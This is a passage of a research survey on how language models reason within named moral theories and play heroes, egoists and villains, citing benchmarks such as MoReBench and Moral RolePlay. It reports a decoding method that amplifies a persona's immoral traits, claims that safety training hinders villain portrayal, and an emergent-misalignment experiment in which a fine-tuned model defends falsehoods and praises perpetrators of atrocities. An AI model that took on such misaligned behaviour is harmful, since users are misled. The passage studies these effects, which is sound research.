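*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee, Calcott and colleagues, 2025) is a more systematic test. Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write scoring criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. A separate set of 150 dilemmas tests five named theories, with 30 for each. The model receives a paragraph defining the theory and has to use it to reason and decide. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, and another model checks the answer against it. An answer that meets every desirable criterion and no undesirable one scores 100.

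Besides the theories of Kant and Bentham, the set includes Aristotle's virtue ethics, in which the right act is what a person of good character would do, and two theories based on agreement. In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, moral principles are those that nobody could reasonably reject, and each person's standpoint has equal weight. David Gauthier's contractarianism bases morality on rules that rational, self-interested people would accept in a bargain because each gains from it.

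The table shows average scores for 14 models' final answers and thinking traces (the reasoning text a model produces before it answers). The last two columns give the final-answer scores of two of the models.

| Theory | Final answers | Thinking traces | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant | 77.4 | 65.9 | 81.3 | 73.2 |
| Bentham | 76.0 | 64.8 | 80.7 | 66.4 |
| Aristotle | 73.5 | 58.0 | 76.2 | 63.6 |
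| Scanlon | 73.1 | 62.6 | 78.9 | 65.4 |
| Gauthier | 68.8 | 56.7 | 78.3 | 55.6 |

The models did best with Kant and Bentham and worst with Gauthier, whose theory produced the lowest final-answer score for 11 of the 14 models. Virtue ethics scored near the bottom in the thinking traces but not in the final answers. The answers are the better guide, because companies such as OpenAI tend to release only summaries of their models' traces. Chiu and colleagues suggest that models favour Kant and Bentham because academic writing discusses them more, or because of how developers train models on people's preferences, but they did not test either explanation.

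Some of the gap between GPT-5 and Claude probably comes from length, since GPT-5's answers were about 50% longer and a longer answer can meet more criteria. Length is less likely to explain Claude's drop of almost 18 points between Kant and Gauthier. All the models are more than a year old, and nobody appears to have repeated the theory test on newer ones.

A score in the seventies is high for this scoring method. Experts who wrote the best arguments they could in about 500 words, on 30 dilemmas from the main set, averaged only 53 and 55.

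Zhu and Lazar (*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, 2026) argue that the main benchmark underrates models because many of its criteria require one line of argument. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite the 44 percent of criteria that it judged too specific, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. The average score of 13 models, including some from 2026, rose from 70.9 to 89.3. But the revised test hardly distinguishes Gemma 3 4B, a small model that scored 89.0, from GPT-5.4, which scored 89.9.

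The rewriting would also defeat the purpose of a test of named theories, because a criterion that most good answers can meet cannot separate a Kantian argument from a utilitarian one. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that scoring by criteria does not show whether a recommendation follows from the argument before it. The invented answer about the loaf could earn points for mentioning respect for persons, considering the child's standing and reaching a clear conclusion, even though the conclusion does not follow.

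### Decisive but pliable

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, tried to improve a model's moral judgement by rewarding it for arguing well. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to confirm that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties as encoded. They posed each dilemma under five theories: Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, social contract theory and care ethics, which emphasises relationships and responsibility for others.

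Gemma-4 4B, a small open model, wrote eight answers to each prompt. The same model then compared every pair of answers in both orders and picked the better argument. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training then made answers like the winners more likely. The judging instructions list 15 aspects of a good argument, such as relevant premises and an appropriate tone, but fidelity to the assigned theory is not one of them.

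The researchers then tested the model on other moral questions.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever side tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

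The paper's title calls this pattern "decisive but pliable." The trained model commits to a verdict more often and keeps it when the options are swapped, but it reaches that verdict within whatever account of the situation the user provides. The model scored its own acceptance of framing, and a larger model that rescored the same replies put the figures at 54.3 and 58.6 percent. Acceptance rose in both sets of scores, but they differ on how common it is. The experiment used only one small model and trained it once in each version.

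De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts needs premises, and that the easiest ones to use are already in the prompt. Another of their results fits this explanation. When they showed the model four worked examples instead of training it, it changed its verdict with the order only 2.1 percent of the time, but it accepted the user's framing in 29 percent of cases.

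After the training, the model used "must" and "should" much more often under every theory, and "because" less. In an early Kantian answer about execution, it wrote that a person has unconditional worth because she is a rational agent who can give herself the moral law. In a later answer to the same dilemma, it wrote that "we must move beyond sentimentality or utilitarian calculus". The early sentence gives a reason for its Kantian premise, while the later one mostly sounds firm. Kantian vocabulary in the Kantian answers also fell, from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand. This does not prove that the answers became less Kantian, since a good Kantian argument needs little jargon, and the researchers did not measure whether the verdicts followed from the theory.

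In 30 dilemmas, Chiu and colleagues replaced models' own reasoning with an expert's argument for the opposite action, and the models changed their choice 81 to 92 percent of the time. When the expert argued for the action they had already chosen, they changed it at most 10 percent of the time. This is partly reassuring because it suggests that the reasoning affects the decision, but it also means that a model can adopt almost any conclusion if given a competent argument for it.

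Because Machiavelli's advice depends on facts, a pliable Machiavelli persona could reason correctly from a user's false claim. If a user says that keeping his word would ruin him, the persona could correctly apply Machiavelli's rule about broken promises without checking whether the claim is true.

### Listing values and taking a side

A model that seems fair to many moral views may be listing the values that bear on a choice, leaving the conflict between them unresolved, or speaking wholly from one contested outlook when asked to. A model can be good at listing values and still be unable to speak from a single outlook.

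Even old, small models can easily list the considerations relevant to a moral dilemma. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write scoring criteria for 100 dilemmas, as philosophers had done. Llama 3.1 8B's criteria covered 86 percent of what the philosophers had included, and Claude Opus 4.6's covered 89 percent. When the models had to argue for an answer instead, Llama scored 53.5 and Claude 70.9. This comparison somewhat favors the lists, since a list can include considerations that an argument has good reason to leave out.

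Leaving a moral conflict unresolved is harder for models. The small model in *Consistency Is Not Validity* recognised the ambiguity in only 16 percent of the highly ambiguous dilemmas before training and 19 percent afterwards. Chiu and colleagues noticed that Claude models often recommended a "nuanced compromise" in their thinking traces without giving concrete steps. A compromise can be sensible, but proposing one also makes it easy to avoid admitting that something of value will be lost. Machiavelli thought that most men ruin themselves by looking for a middle way, so a Machiavelli persona that always found one would misrepresent him.

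*How much of a pluralist is ChatGPT?* (*AI and Society*, 2026) tried to measure pluralism directly. The researchers gave four chatbots 12 short stories, each about two people who differ, for example over the death penalty or eating meat. The chatbot chose the person it identified with more. It then rated, from 1 to 5, whether both could be justified and whether it would use a magic wand to make everyone think or act like the person it had chosen. The researchers compared 120 chatbot runs with the answers of 335 people.

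The chatbots were more willing than people to accept that both sides of a disagreement could be justified. They were about as willing as people to leave the disagreement in place, but less willing on some charged issues, including the death penalty. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most pluralist and ChatGPT 4o the least. Both models date from 2024, so the ranking is of little use for judging current models.

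*The magic wand survey*, the questionnaire behind the study, measures tolerance of disagreement between people, which is different from value pluralism as Berlin understood it. One of its stories compares a professional thief on an island without police with a man who works for his living. A value pluralist can believe that real values conflict and still say that the thief is wrong. Someone might also refuse to use the wand out of respect for other people's freedom of thought, while being certain that those people are mistaken. The chatbots answered as themselves, without giving reasons, so the study doesn't show whether they could argue for a view they had not chosen.

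These tests can penalize answers that speak wholly from one outlook. A scoring guide in *MoReBench* for a dilemma about a sick climber deducts three points if an answer calls one option universally correct, as some strict moralists would. Wu and colleagues gave personas higher marks for remaining neutral about values. These are reasonable standards for an adviser, but a faithful Nietzsche persona would score badly on them. Asked whether society should try to abolish suffering, a Nietzsche persona might mention compassion, the benefits of hardship and the need for balance. That answer would be sensible, but it would leave out Nietzsche's distinctive claim that suffering is not bad in itself.

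A persona's position may also change depending on which other views are present. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) had OpenAI's o3 model play panels of six people, most representing an ethical theory, who debated how to share 32 ventilators among 58 patients. For a second debate, Zohny replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist with a Kantian and a legal adviser. Both panels chose the same policy, for different reasons, but the four members who stayed, including a consequentialist and a virtue ethicist, ended the second debate with different positions than they had at the end of the first.

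This change may still be faithful to the theory. If the lawyer points out that a policy would damage public trust, a consequentialist ought to count that damage. With only one debate per panel, the change could also be due to chance. In Zohny's set-up, each persona's instructions included a list of "forbidden moves", arguments that its theory rules out, and such a list would be useful for historical figures too. For Machiavelli, it could include calling Agathocles glorious or denying that mercy is a virtue.

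### The theories these tests leave out

None of these tests includes egoism, Nietzsche's ethics or Machiavelli's civic morality. Good scores on the tested theories would not carry over easily to these outlooks, which reject premises that the tested theories share. Bentham counts everyone's welfare equally, Scanlon gives every standpoint equal weight, and Kant requires respect for every person as an end. Nietzsche denied that people have equal worth, and a model could score 100 on all three theories without arguing from that premise. Virtue ethics seems closer to his view because it is concerned with character and flourishing. But the definition in *MoReBench* lists compassion and justice among the virtues and describes flourishing as a goal for human beings in general, while Nietzsche thought that different people need different moralities.

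Utilitarianism is the named theory closest to Machiavelli's outlook, since he judges many actions by their results. But a utilitarian deciding whether to deceive an invading army has to count the invaders' welfare as much as the citizens', while on Berlin's reading, Machiavelli cares about the strength and glory of his own city. A Machiavelli persona that justified the deception because it would save the most lives overall would be giving a utilitarian's argument for a verdict Machiavelli might accept.

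Of the theories tested, Gauthier's is the closest to Rand's, because both begin with rational self-interest. The models did worst on it, but this is only a weak reason to expect them to do badly with Rand, since GPT-5 scored just three points lower for Gauthier than for Kant. Gauthier and Rand also differ about why a trader should be honest. Gauthier's trader keeps to the rules because everyone gains if others do the same. Rand's trader refuses to cheat because a cheat fakes reality and lives as a parasite, and Rand denied that rational people's interests conflict. A model that gave Rand the argument from mutual advantage would reach her verdict but misstate her reasons for it.

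The *MoReBench* method could test how well models represent these outlooks if scholars of each thinker wrote the definitions and criteria. On the question about breaking promises, a Machiavelli persona could gain points for stating both of his conditions and lose equal points for saying either that good and evil do not exist or that a ruler must always keep his word. The definition in the prompt would need care because it gives the model part of the answer. Someone who types "answer as Nietzsche" into a chatbot supplies no definition, so a fair test would have to run each question with and without one.

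## How well models play heroes, egoists and villains from fiction

Tests of named moral theories leave out egoism and ruthlessness, but researchers have used novels to test how models portray selfish and cruel people. Fiction also makes grading easier, because the novelist has settled what each character says and does in a scene, and a grader can compare a model's version with the text. No such record exists of what a historical figure like Machiavelli would have done in a situation he never faced. None of the tests below appears to have included Machiavelli, Nietzsche or Rand, so any conclusions about those three have to be inferred.

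### A character's views and the author's

A fictional character's views may differ from the author's. In Fyodor Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan Karamazov argues that without immortality everything is permitted. He also rejects any future harmony that depends on the suffering of children. Dostoevsky was an Orthodox Christian, and he meant the next part of the novel, about the monk Zosima, as an answer to Ivan. Later a servant murders Ivan's father and tells Ivan that he acted on Ivan's idea, and Ivan breaks down. People still quote "everything is permitted" as if it were Dostoevsky's opinion.

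Nietzsche is closer to Zarathustra, the prophet he used to present some of his central ideas in *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883–85). But the book's notorious advice that a man visiting women should not forget the whip comes from an old woman Zarathustra meets. Rand's link to her hero is clearer, since she opened "The Objectivist Ethics" by quoting John Galt, from *Atlas Shrugged*, as the best representative of her ethics. Machiavelli, by contrast, had no part in writing Machevill, the character Marlowe named after him.

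A model trained on quotation pages could easily attribute a character's line to the author. Nobody appears to have tested this, but a simple test would be to ask an Ivan Karamazov persona and a Dostoevsky persona whether a future paradise could justify the suffering of children. The Ivan persona should say that it could not. The Dostoevsky persona should admit the force of Ivan's objection and then answer it from faith. If both gave Ivan's speech, the model would have confused the author with the character.

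### Four moral levels

The largest test of how well models play heroes and villains is Moral RolePlay, which researchers at the Chinese company Tencent introduced in November 2025 in *Too Good to be Bad*. They took an existing collection of scenes from books and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to assign each character to one of four moral levels. Villains made up only 2.6 percent of the 54,591 portrayals in the collection, so the researchers drew a test set of 800 characters, 200 from each level.

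| Level | Description | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Moral paragons | Virtuous, heroic and altruistic | 3.21 |
| 2. Flawed but good | Well-meaning, with faults or questionable methods | 3.14 |
| 3. Egoists | Self-serving and manipulative, putting their own interests first | 2.71 |
| 4. Villains | Malicious, seeking to harm others or cause chaos | 2.62 |

Each model received a character profile and the opening of a scene, with an instruction to perform as an expert actor. One paragon is Jean Valjean, the former convict in *Les Misérables*, as he decides whether to let an innocent man go to prison in his place. One villain is Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel boy king of *Game of Thrones*, facing a hungry crowd. Another model then looked for places where the performance contradicted the character's traits and gave each lapse a severity from 1 to 5. The score is

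S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dm + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the severities, Dm is the largest of them and T is the number of times the character speaks. Suppose the rater finds two lapses, of severity 3 and 2, in a character who speaks four times. Then D is 5, Dm is 3 and T is 4, so the score is 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.8.

Models scored lower at each step down the moral scale, but nearly three quarters of the total drop came between flawed but good characters and egoists. They scored almost as low on egoists as on villains. The drop from flawed but good characters to egoists ranged from 0.24 for a version of DeepSeek V3.1 to 0.65 for Qwen3-Max, and it appeared whether the prompt told the model "you are" the character or "you are playing" the character.

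Scores fall consistently but modestly. An extra point of severity lowers a score by 0.5 or 0.6, so the difference between paragons and villains, 0.59, amounts to about one more point of severity per character. Because longer performances give more chances for error, scores also include a length bonus. A character who speaks three more times gains 0.45, slightly more than the fall at the egoists, so if models wrote fewer lines for egoists, part of that fall could come from the bonus.

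### Open aggression in place of cunning

The Tencent researchers describe a common failure in which a model replaces a villain's scheming with open hostility. In their example, from a fantasy series, Maeve, an ancient and manipulative queen, wants to get into the tower of the suspicious king Erawan. In the original scene, she tries to seduce him by changing her shape to look like other women, and he turns her away. Claude Opus 4.1 instead wrote a shouting match in which Maeve called Erawan an "arrogant fool" and he threatened to send her back in pieces. GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, wrote a quieter contest in which each character probed the other for weaknesses. It had the highest villain score of the 18 models, 2.96.

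The Claude version caricatures both characters by making them more openly hostile while dropping the patience and calculation that make them dangerous. A low villain score therefore doesn't show that a model made the villain too nice. A Machiavelli persona with the same error would keep the ruler's use of force but lose his use of deception.

The example also raises doubts about the rater. It deducted four points from GLM-4.6 because Maeve impersonated Erawan's brother, which it called reckless and slightly out of character. But in the book she impersonates two other people in the same scene. The rater had a list of traits to check, and it could not judge from a trait such as "sophisticated" how far Queen Maeve would go to deceive someone.

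The scores for individual traits only partly support the researchers' explanation. Across the 77 traits they classified, the average penalty was 3.16 for positive traits, 3.23 for neutral ones and 3.41 for negative ones. Among the villains' negative traits, hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness had the highest penalties, at about 3.5. But loyalty was at least as difficult. Loyal paragons averaged 3.43, about the same as manipulative egoists, and loyal villains averaged 3.74, more than hypocritical ones. If models failed only at traits that conflict with being honest and helpful, loyalty should have been easy.

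Individual villains don't fit a simple pattern either. Francis Begbie, the violent bully in *Trainspotting*, was among the easiest for models to play, as one would expect if they readily supply aggression. Kate in *East of Eden*, who hides her malice behind an innocent manner, was among the hardest. But John Beecham, the murderer in *The Alienist*, was the hardest of all, even though his profile begins with the word "violent".

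Letting models reason step by step before responding made little difference. Seven of the models could run with or without reasoning. With it, their average score for paragons stayed at 3.23, and their averages for the other three levels fell by between 0.02 and 0.05. Three of the seven played villains slightly better with reasoning, and four slightly worse. The researchers suggest that reasoning may make models overcautious, but the changes are too small and inconsistent to need an explanation.

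### Is safety training the cause?

The Tencent researchers blame safety training for the fall in scores. They point out that the Claude models, known for strong safety training, ranked between 10th and 16th at playing villains, though they were near the top of a leaderboard based on people's votes for the better of two chatbot replies. But a low villain score may only mean that a model is mediocre at playing any character. A better measure is how far each model's score drops from paragons to villains, which can be calculated from the researchers' figures for the seven models that could run both ways.

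| Model | Paragons | Villains | Fall | Fall with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.23 | 2.48 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.15 | 2.43 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.19 | 2.48 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.20 | 2.56 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 3.32 | 2.71 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.39 | 2.80 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| GLM-4.5 | 3.15 | 2.69 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

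A Claude model has the largest fall in each column, but Grok 4 Fast is close behind both times, and the order changes so much when reasoning is on that the ranking means little. The test also included no models without safety training to compare these falls with. Villains may be harder to play for reasons other than safety training. They are rarer in the collection, and probably in books generally. Deceit is also hard to write, because the writer has to keep track of what is true, what the liar says and what the victim believes.

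Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, came closer to testing the cause. They wrote profiles of 109 known characters from films, dramas and animations and 102 invented ones, and GPT-4o labelled each character as moral or immoral. Three graduate students checked 40 of the labels and agreed with 36. Five open models then played the characters in interviews and in three-character scenes. All five did worse with immoral characters in both settings. Whether a character was known or invented made little difference, though it might matter more if the models had only a name instead of a 600-word profile.

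They then compared the open model OLMo 3.1 32B before and after preference training. In this stage, developers show a model pairs of replies and make the preferred one more likely. The table compares scenes with at most one immoral character to scenes with two or three.

| | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the profiles, mostly moral scenes | 15.9 | 16.7 |
| Fidelity to the profiles, mostly immoral scenes | 13.4 | 7.0 |
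| Overall score, mostly moral scenes | 19.7 | 25.4 |
| Overall score, mostly immoral scenes | 15.4 | 17.8 |

Fidelity to immoral characters fell by almost half, while fidelity to moral ones rose slightly. This is the best evidence that post-training makes models worse at playing bad people, because the two versions shared everything up to that stage. But it doesn't show that safety training is the cause, since preference training also rewards replies for being useful, clear and pleasant. The overall gap between the two kinds of scene was already 4.3 points before this training, more than half of the 7.6 points measured after it. Some of that original gap may come from the earlier version's training on examples of how an assistant should reply.

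Jun and colleagues also rewrote profiles to make moral characters immoral and immoral characters moral. For DeepSeek V3.2, making characters immoral lowered the score by 19.9 points, while making them moral raised it by only 1.8. One explanation is that any rewriting makes a portrayal worse, perhaps because the new values clash with the unchanged personal details. If rewriting lowers the score equally in both directions, it accounts for about 9 points and the change in morality for about 11. The effect of morality is then close to the 9.2-point gap between the original moral and immoral scenes, which suggests that the models' difficulty depends on the values in the profile rather than the character's identity.

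The models kept a character's manner better than the character's values. Scores held fairly steady as more characters had unpleasant personalities, but fell steeply as more had bad motives, especially in the profile entries for morality and goals. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* describes a similar result from RVBench, a smaller benchmark that scores the values of 25 characters. The models tested fell short in keeping those values consistent and stable. If the pattern extends to historical figures, a model playing Machiavelli could sound suitably dry and worldly while pursuing the aims of a modern mediator.

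The models had not lost the ability to play immoral characters, because Jun and colleagues recovered much of it without any retraining. Their method runs the model twice at every step, once with the full profile and once with a cleaned profile that leaves out the immoral entries. Writing z for the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a token, the new value is

z(new) = z(full) + [z(full) − z(cleaned)]

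Suppose a character can either lie or tell the truth, and the model gives the lie a probability of 30 percent with the full profile and 10 percent with the cleaned one. The formula raises the chance of a lie to 62 percent because the immoral entries made lying more likely. Fidelity in mostly immoral scenes rose from 6.4 to 14.4 for Qwen3-8B and from 15.8 to 24.4 for Mistral Small. A separate safety model flagged fewer than 1 percent of the lines as unsafe. Telling Qwen3-8B more firmly to stay in character raised its overall score for those scenes by less than a point.

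The same result suggests that this study's rater, GPT-4o, did not simply give pleasant characters higher scores. If it had, strengthening the immoral entries would have lowered the scores. The interviews are less convincing because one of their five criteria is control of toxic language, so a faithful portrayal of a villain could lose marks.

### Egoists who do not manipulate

The sharp fall at the egoists may not mean that models would play Rand badly, because the benchmark defines egoists differently than she did. Moral RolePlay defines them as both self-serving and manipulative, and 135 of the 200 have "manipulative" among their traits. Rand thought that a rational egoist deals with other people as a trader and never sacrifices them to himself. Howard Roark, the architect in her novel *The Fountainhead*, lives for his own work and has no interest in controlling anyone. He would be hard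 to place on the scale, because he is too self-interested for the top level and fits the definition of the third level only in his concern for himself.

The results therefore can't show whether models have trouble with self-interest or with manipulation. A test relevant to Rand would need to compare honest egoists with dishonest egoists and with honest altruists. A model that plays Roark as a schemer would be confusing self-interest with manipulation, as the benchmark's definition does.

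Machiavelli and Nietzsche would be just as hard to place. A ruler who lies to save his city could belong with the well-meaning characters who use questionable methods, and Berlin's reading would put Machiavelli in that group. Machiavelli's reputation would put him with the egoists or the villains. Anyone using the benchmark to predict how well models play him would have to choose between these readings first, because the average score is 3.14 on the first and about 2.7 on the second. Nietzsche is hard to place because the scale puts altruism at the top, a ranking he rejected.

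### Predicting a character's choice

Playing a scene convincingly is a different skill from predicting what a character would decide. *Character is Destiny* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested prediction with LifeChoice, a benchmark of 1,462 character decisions from 388 novels. For each one, a model received material from the story up to that point and chose among four options. GPT-4 wrote the questions from literary experts' analyses of the books, and students removed the poor ones. Researchers still use LifeChoice, for instance in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), but the original scores come from models that are now very old.

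The best model, GPT-4 with a method for finding relevant passages, chose correctly 68 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Three students got 92 percent when they read the full text of the story so far, but 75 percent when they had only the same extracts as GPT-4. Most of the gap between the model and the human readers came from what the extracts left out, although the comparison covers only six novels. When Xu and colleagues told GPT-4 the character's motive, its accuracy rose to 97 percent, so the hard part was working out the motive.

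One of their examples is Jean Valjean's dilemma, which Moral RolePlay also uses. The options are to keep silent, help the accused man run away, look for a legal loophole, or confess and sacrifice himself. A model could pick the confession without knowing anything about Valjean, because it is the noblest option. Michael Corleone in *The Godfather* is a better test, because he decides to kill his father's enemies when a more law-abiding man would go to the authorities. Xu and colleagues did not report separate results for good and bad choices, so the overall accuracy may hide a preference for decent ones. They did find that models had trouble with crime and mystery novels, in which, they say, characters often act abnormally.

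Valjean has to choose between two things he values, his duty to the accused man and the new life he has built. In *Operation Veja*, Liu, Kumdam and colleagues (2026) argue that models handle such conflicts badly. In their experience, a model that has to write a character who is both eager to share her knowledge and guarded with strangers settles on one trait and makes her gushing or rude. They had people write conversations for such a character from a profile of her values and experiences, and had Gemini write others from a much simpler brief. A model judge preferred the human versions 43 times and Gemini's 28 times, with 29 ties. This is weak evidence, because a lead of that size could arise by chance about one time in ten and the human writers had the better brief. But if Liu and colleagues are right, a model's persona would tend to oversimplify the conflict that Berlin found in Machiavelli,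 between saving one's soul and saving one's city.

### Characters who change

Fixed levels and single decisions also leave out how characters develop. *ARCANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models track this development. Each of its 570 character arcs follows one value, motive or relationship through the phases of a novel, and each of its 4,854 test scenarios puts the same question to the character at every phase. In one arc, Harry Potter moves from wanting wrongdoers punished to forgiving them. When a scenario has a former bully ask for his help ten years later, a model playing Harry should refuse in the early phase, hesitate in the middle and agree at the end.

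Song and colleagues tested six models on characters from five books, including *Anna Karenina* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*. A model judge scored how well each answer matched the action and reasoning expected at that phase of the character's arc, and whether the answers changed in the right direction across phases. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 2026 model, averaged 52.4 out of 100 when given only the character's name and the chapter. Passages and summaries from the book raised the average to 57.7 at best, and a description of the character's arc so far raised it to 62.4. In scenes from the book, the arc description was hardly better than the best of the other aids. It helped most when the scenario moved the character to another era, as when people ask Machiavelli about modern politics.

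The name of the arc and a label for the current phase helped DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3-32B almost as much as a full description forty times as long. An arc for a different character from the same novel did not produce the same gain. These models had apparently learned a good deal about the characters but failed to infer from a chapter number which stage a character had reached.

One reason to discount part of the result is that the same automated process wrote both the arcs and the expected answers, so a model that received an arc also received the interpretation of the character used to write the answers. Human annotators approved the arcs in the main test, but Song and colleagues admit that their readings of the characters are not the only defensible ones. For example, they place Harry's turn to forgiveness in the fifth book, but at the end of that book he blames his teacher Snape for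 his godfather's death and takes some pleasure in doing so.

The method would suit thinkers who changed their minds. Nietzsche admired Richard Wagner in his first book, in 1872, but was attacking him in print by 1888. Rand cut the Nietzschean lines from *We the Living*. If historical figures are like these characters, a user will get a more accurate persona by naming the period as well as the person. There is a hint that this might work, because one of the five books is the autobiography of a real person, Benjamin Franklin. But the book is Franklin's own account of how he improved, and the test does not check it against his life.

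### Machiavellian and humane personalities

The last group of tests uses personality types instead of named characters. A team led by Nuermaimaiti Wubuli published one in *Ethics & Behavior* in 2026. The fullest available account of it is *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality*, from the newsletter Beautiful Minds, whose author helped create one of the scales used in the study. The team compared responses from 404 people in China with 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek. They told the models to answer moral dilemmas as someone high in a dark trait (Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy or sadism) or in a light one, such as faith in humanity.

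They scored the choices with the CNI model, which separates three influences on a decision: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for doing nothing (I). Take a dilemma in which an action would break a norm but do more good than harm. The chance that someone refuses to act is

(1 − C) × [N + (1 − N) × I]

If C is 0.2 and I is 0.5, a person with an N of 0.4 will refuse 56 percent of the time. With an N of zero, the person will still refuse 40 percent of the time, but only because they prefer doing nothing.

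The models' dark personas were less sensitive to norms than their light ones, as is true of people with those traits. But the dark personas' sensitivity was close to zero, far lower than that of any real group in the study. The models also gave nearly the same answers for all four dark traits, even after the researchers explained how the traits differed. The same happened with the light traits. According to Beautiful Minds, Wubuli's team concluded that the models had "only a preliminary simulation capacity".

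Jiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When AI “possesses” personality*, reached a more favourable conclusion from a similar comparison. They compared 4,832 responses from GPT-4 and the Chinese model ERNIE 4.0 with responses from 370 people. They found that the models could simulate different levels of good and evil personality, and that the assigned personality significantly changed the models' moral judgements. The two studies are compatible, because a model may be able to make a persona more or less evil on request but be unable to portray one kind of bad person differently from another.

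An N of zero is a fair numerical description of amorality. A model that confused Machiavelli with the people psychologists call Machiavellian would also give him an N of zero. But Machiavelli's advice depends on necessity, so a faithful persona would break the norm in some dilemmas and keep it in others. A tester could check this by varying whether the city's safety is at stake.

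## What happens inside a model when it takes on a persona

Benchmarks and questionnaires measure what a model writes but don't explain why. A model playing Machiavelli might recommend treachery because training linked his name with villains, or because it adopts a ruthless tone for any notorious figure. Researchers have begun to distinguish such causes by examining models' internal activity. They have mostly studied personas of scientists, invented villains and generic roles, so their results are only indirect evidence of how models represent the moral doctrines of Machiavelli, Nietzsche and Rand.

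### Truth probes and sparse autoencoders

A model processes text in successive stages called layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, and each list marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Texts that share a property often differ from other texts in a consistent direction in that space.

Researchers use a truth probe to find one such direction. They run simple true and false statements through the model, record the numbers, and fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups. They can then score a new statement by applying the same weights to its numbers. If the true statements in the training set were also more familiar than the false ones, the score may reflect familiarity instead of truth.

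A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that finds many directions at once, without researchers choosing them beforehand. It learns to rebuild each list of numbers by adding together a few entries from a very large dictionary. Each entry is a direction, called a feature. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, and the name they give it can be wrong.

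### Playing Darwin without adopting his errors

Sturgeon and colleagues used truth probes to study 15 personas. Ten were named people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie, Richard Nixon and Machiavelli, and five were types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each persona, the researchers sorted claims by whether each claim is true today and whether the persona would have accepted it.

| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
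|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The main comparison is between the two false claims, one about the aether and one about the Sun. If playing Darwin changed what the model represents as true, only the claim about the aether should move towards "true".

The researchers created the personas in four ways. Sometimes they described the person in a prompt, supplied up to 32 biographical questions and answers that did not name the person, or fine-tuned the model on 300 answers in character. In the most intensive method, character training, they started from a written account of the person's voice and worldview and also trained the model on self-descriptions written in character. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies of the model on bad medical advice,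 which can produce emergent misalignment, where a model trained on narrow harmful data starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects.

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. To test commitment, the researchers had the model assert a false claim, told it that many experts disagreed, and checked whether it stood by the claim. They also asked it questions whose answers depended on the claim.

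| Training | Rise in probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful fine-tuning | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Ordinary role-play therefore changed what the model said much more than what it represented as true, while emergent misalignment changed both. Character training fell in between. Its probe figure comes from an earlier layer than the one for harmful fine-tuning, and a comparable measure at the later layer gave 0.20, so character training and harmful fine-tuning may differ less than the table suggests.

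The commitment test is harder to interpret. When challenged about the aether, one Darwin persona stayed in character and admitted it was not a physicist. The real Darwin might have said the same, and the researchers' instructions described him as modest and ready to admit uncertainty. But modesty can't be the whole explanation, because 65 percent of the time, models fine-tuned in the same way stood by true claims that their personas would have accepted.

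The misaligned model, by contrast, defended its false claims 56 percent of the time and true ones 35 percent of the time. It often defended even harmless mistakes, such as getting the world's tallest mountain wrong, so the test may measure a general tendency to defend errors. The probe results are more specific, since the largest rises were for statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible.

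Role-play lowered the probe scores of false claims in general, but lowered them less for claims the persona would have believed. With the biographical prompts, Machiavelli fit this pattern in Llama but was one of only two personas to reverse it in Qwen 3 8B. The Llama result is less reliable because it comes from a layer where the probe could not tell true statements from false ones in chat format. Any single persona's score is also noisy, so these results provide little if any evidence about Machiavelli.

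Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate false claims a persona would accept from false claims it would reject. The probe was right 95 percent of the time, and its direction was almost unrelated to the direction for truth. So a model can apparently represent what Darwin would have said separately from what is true. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a faithful persona, but the probe could be detecting some other difference between the two sets, such as how much a claim sounds like old science.

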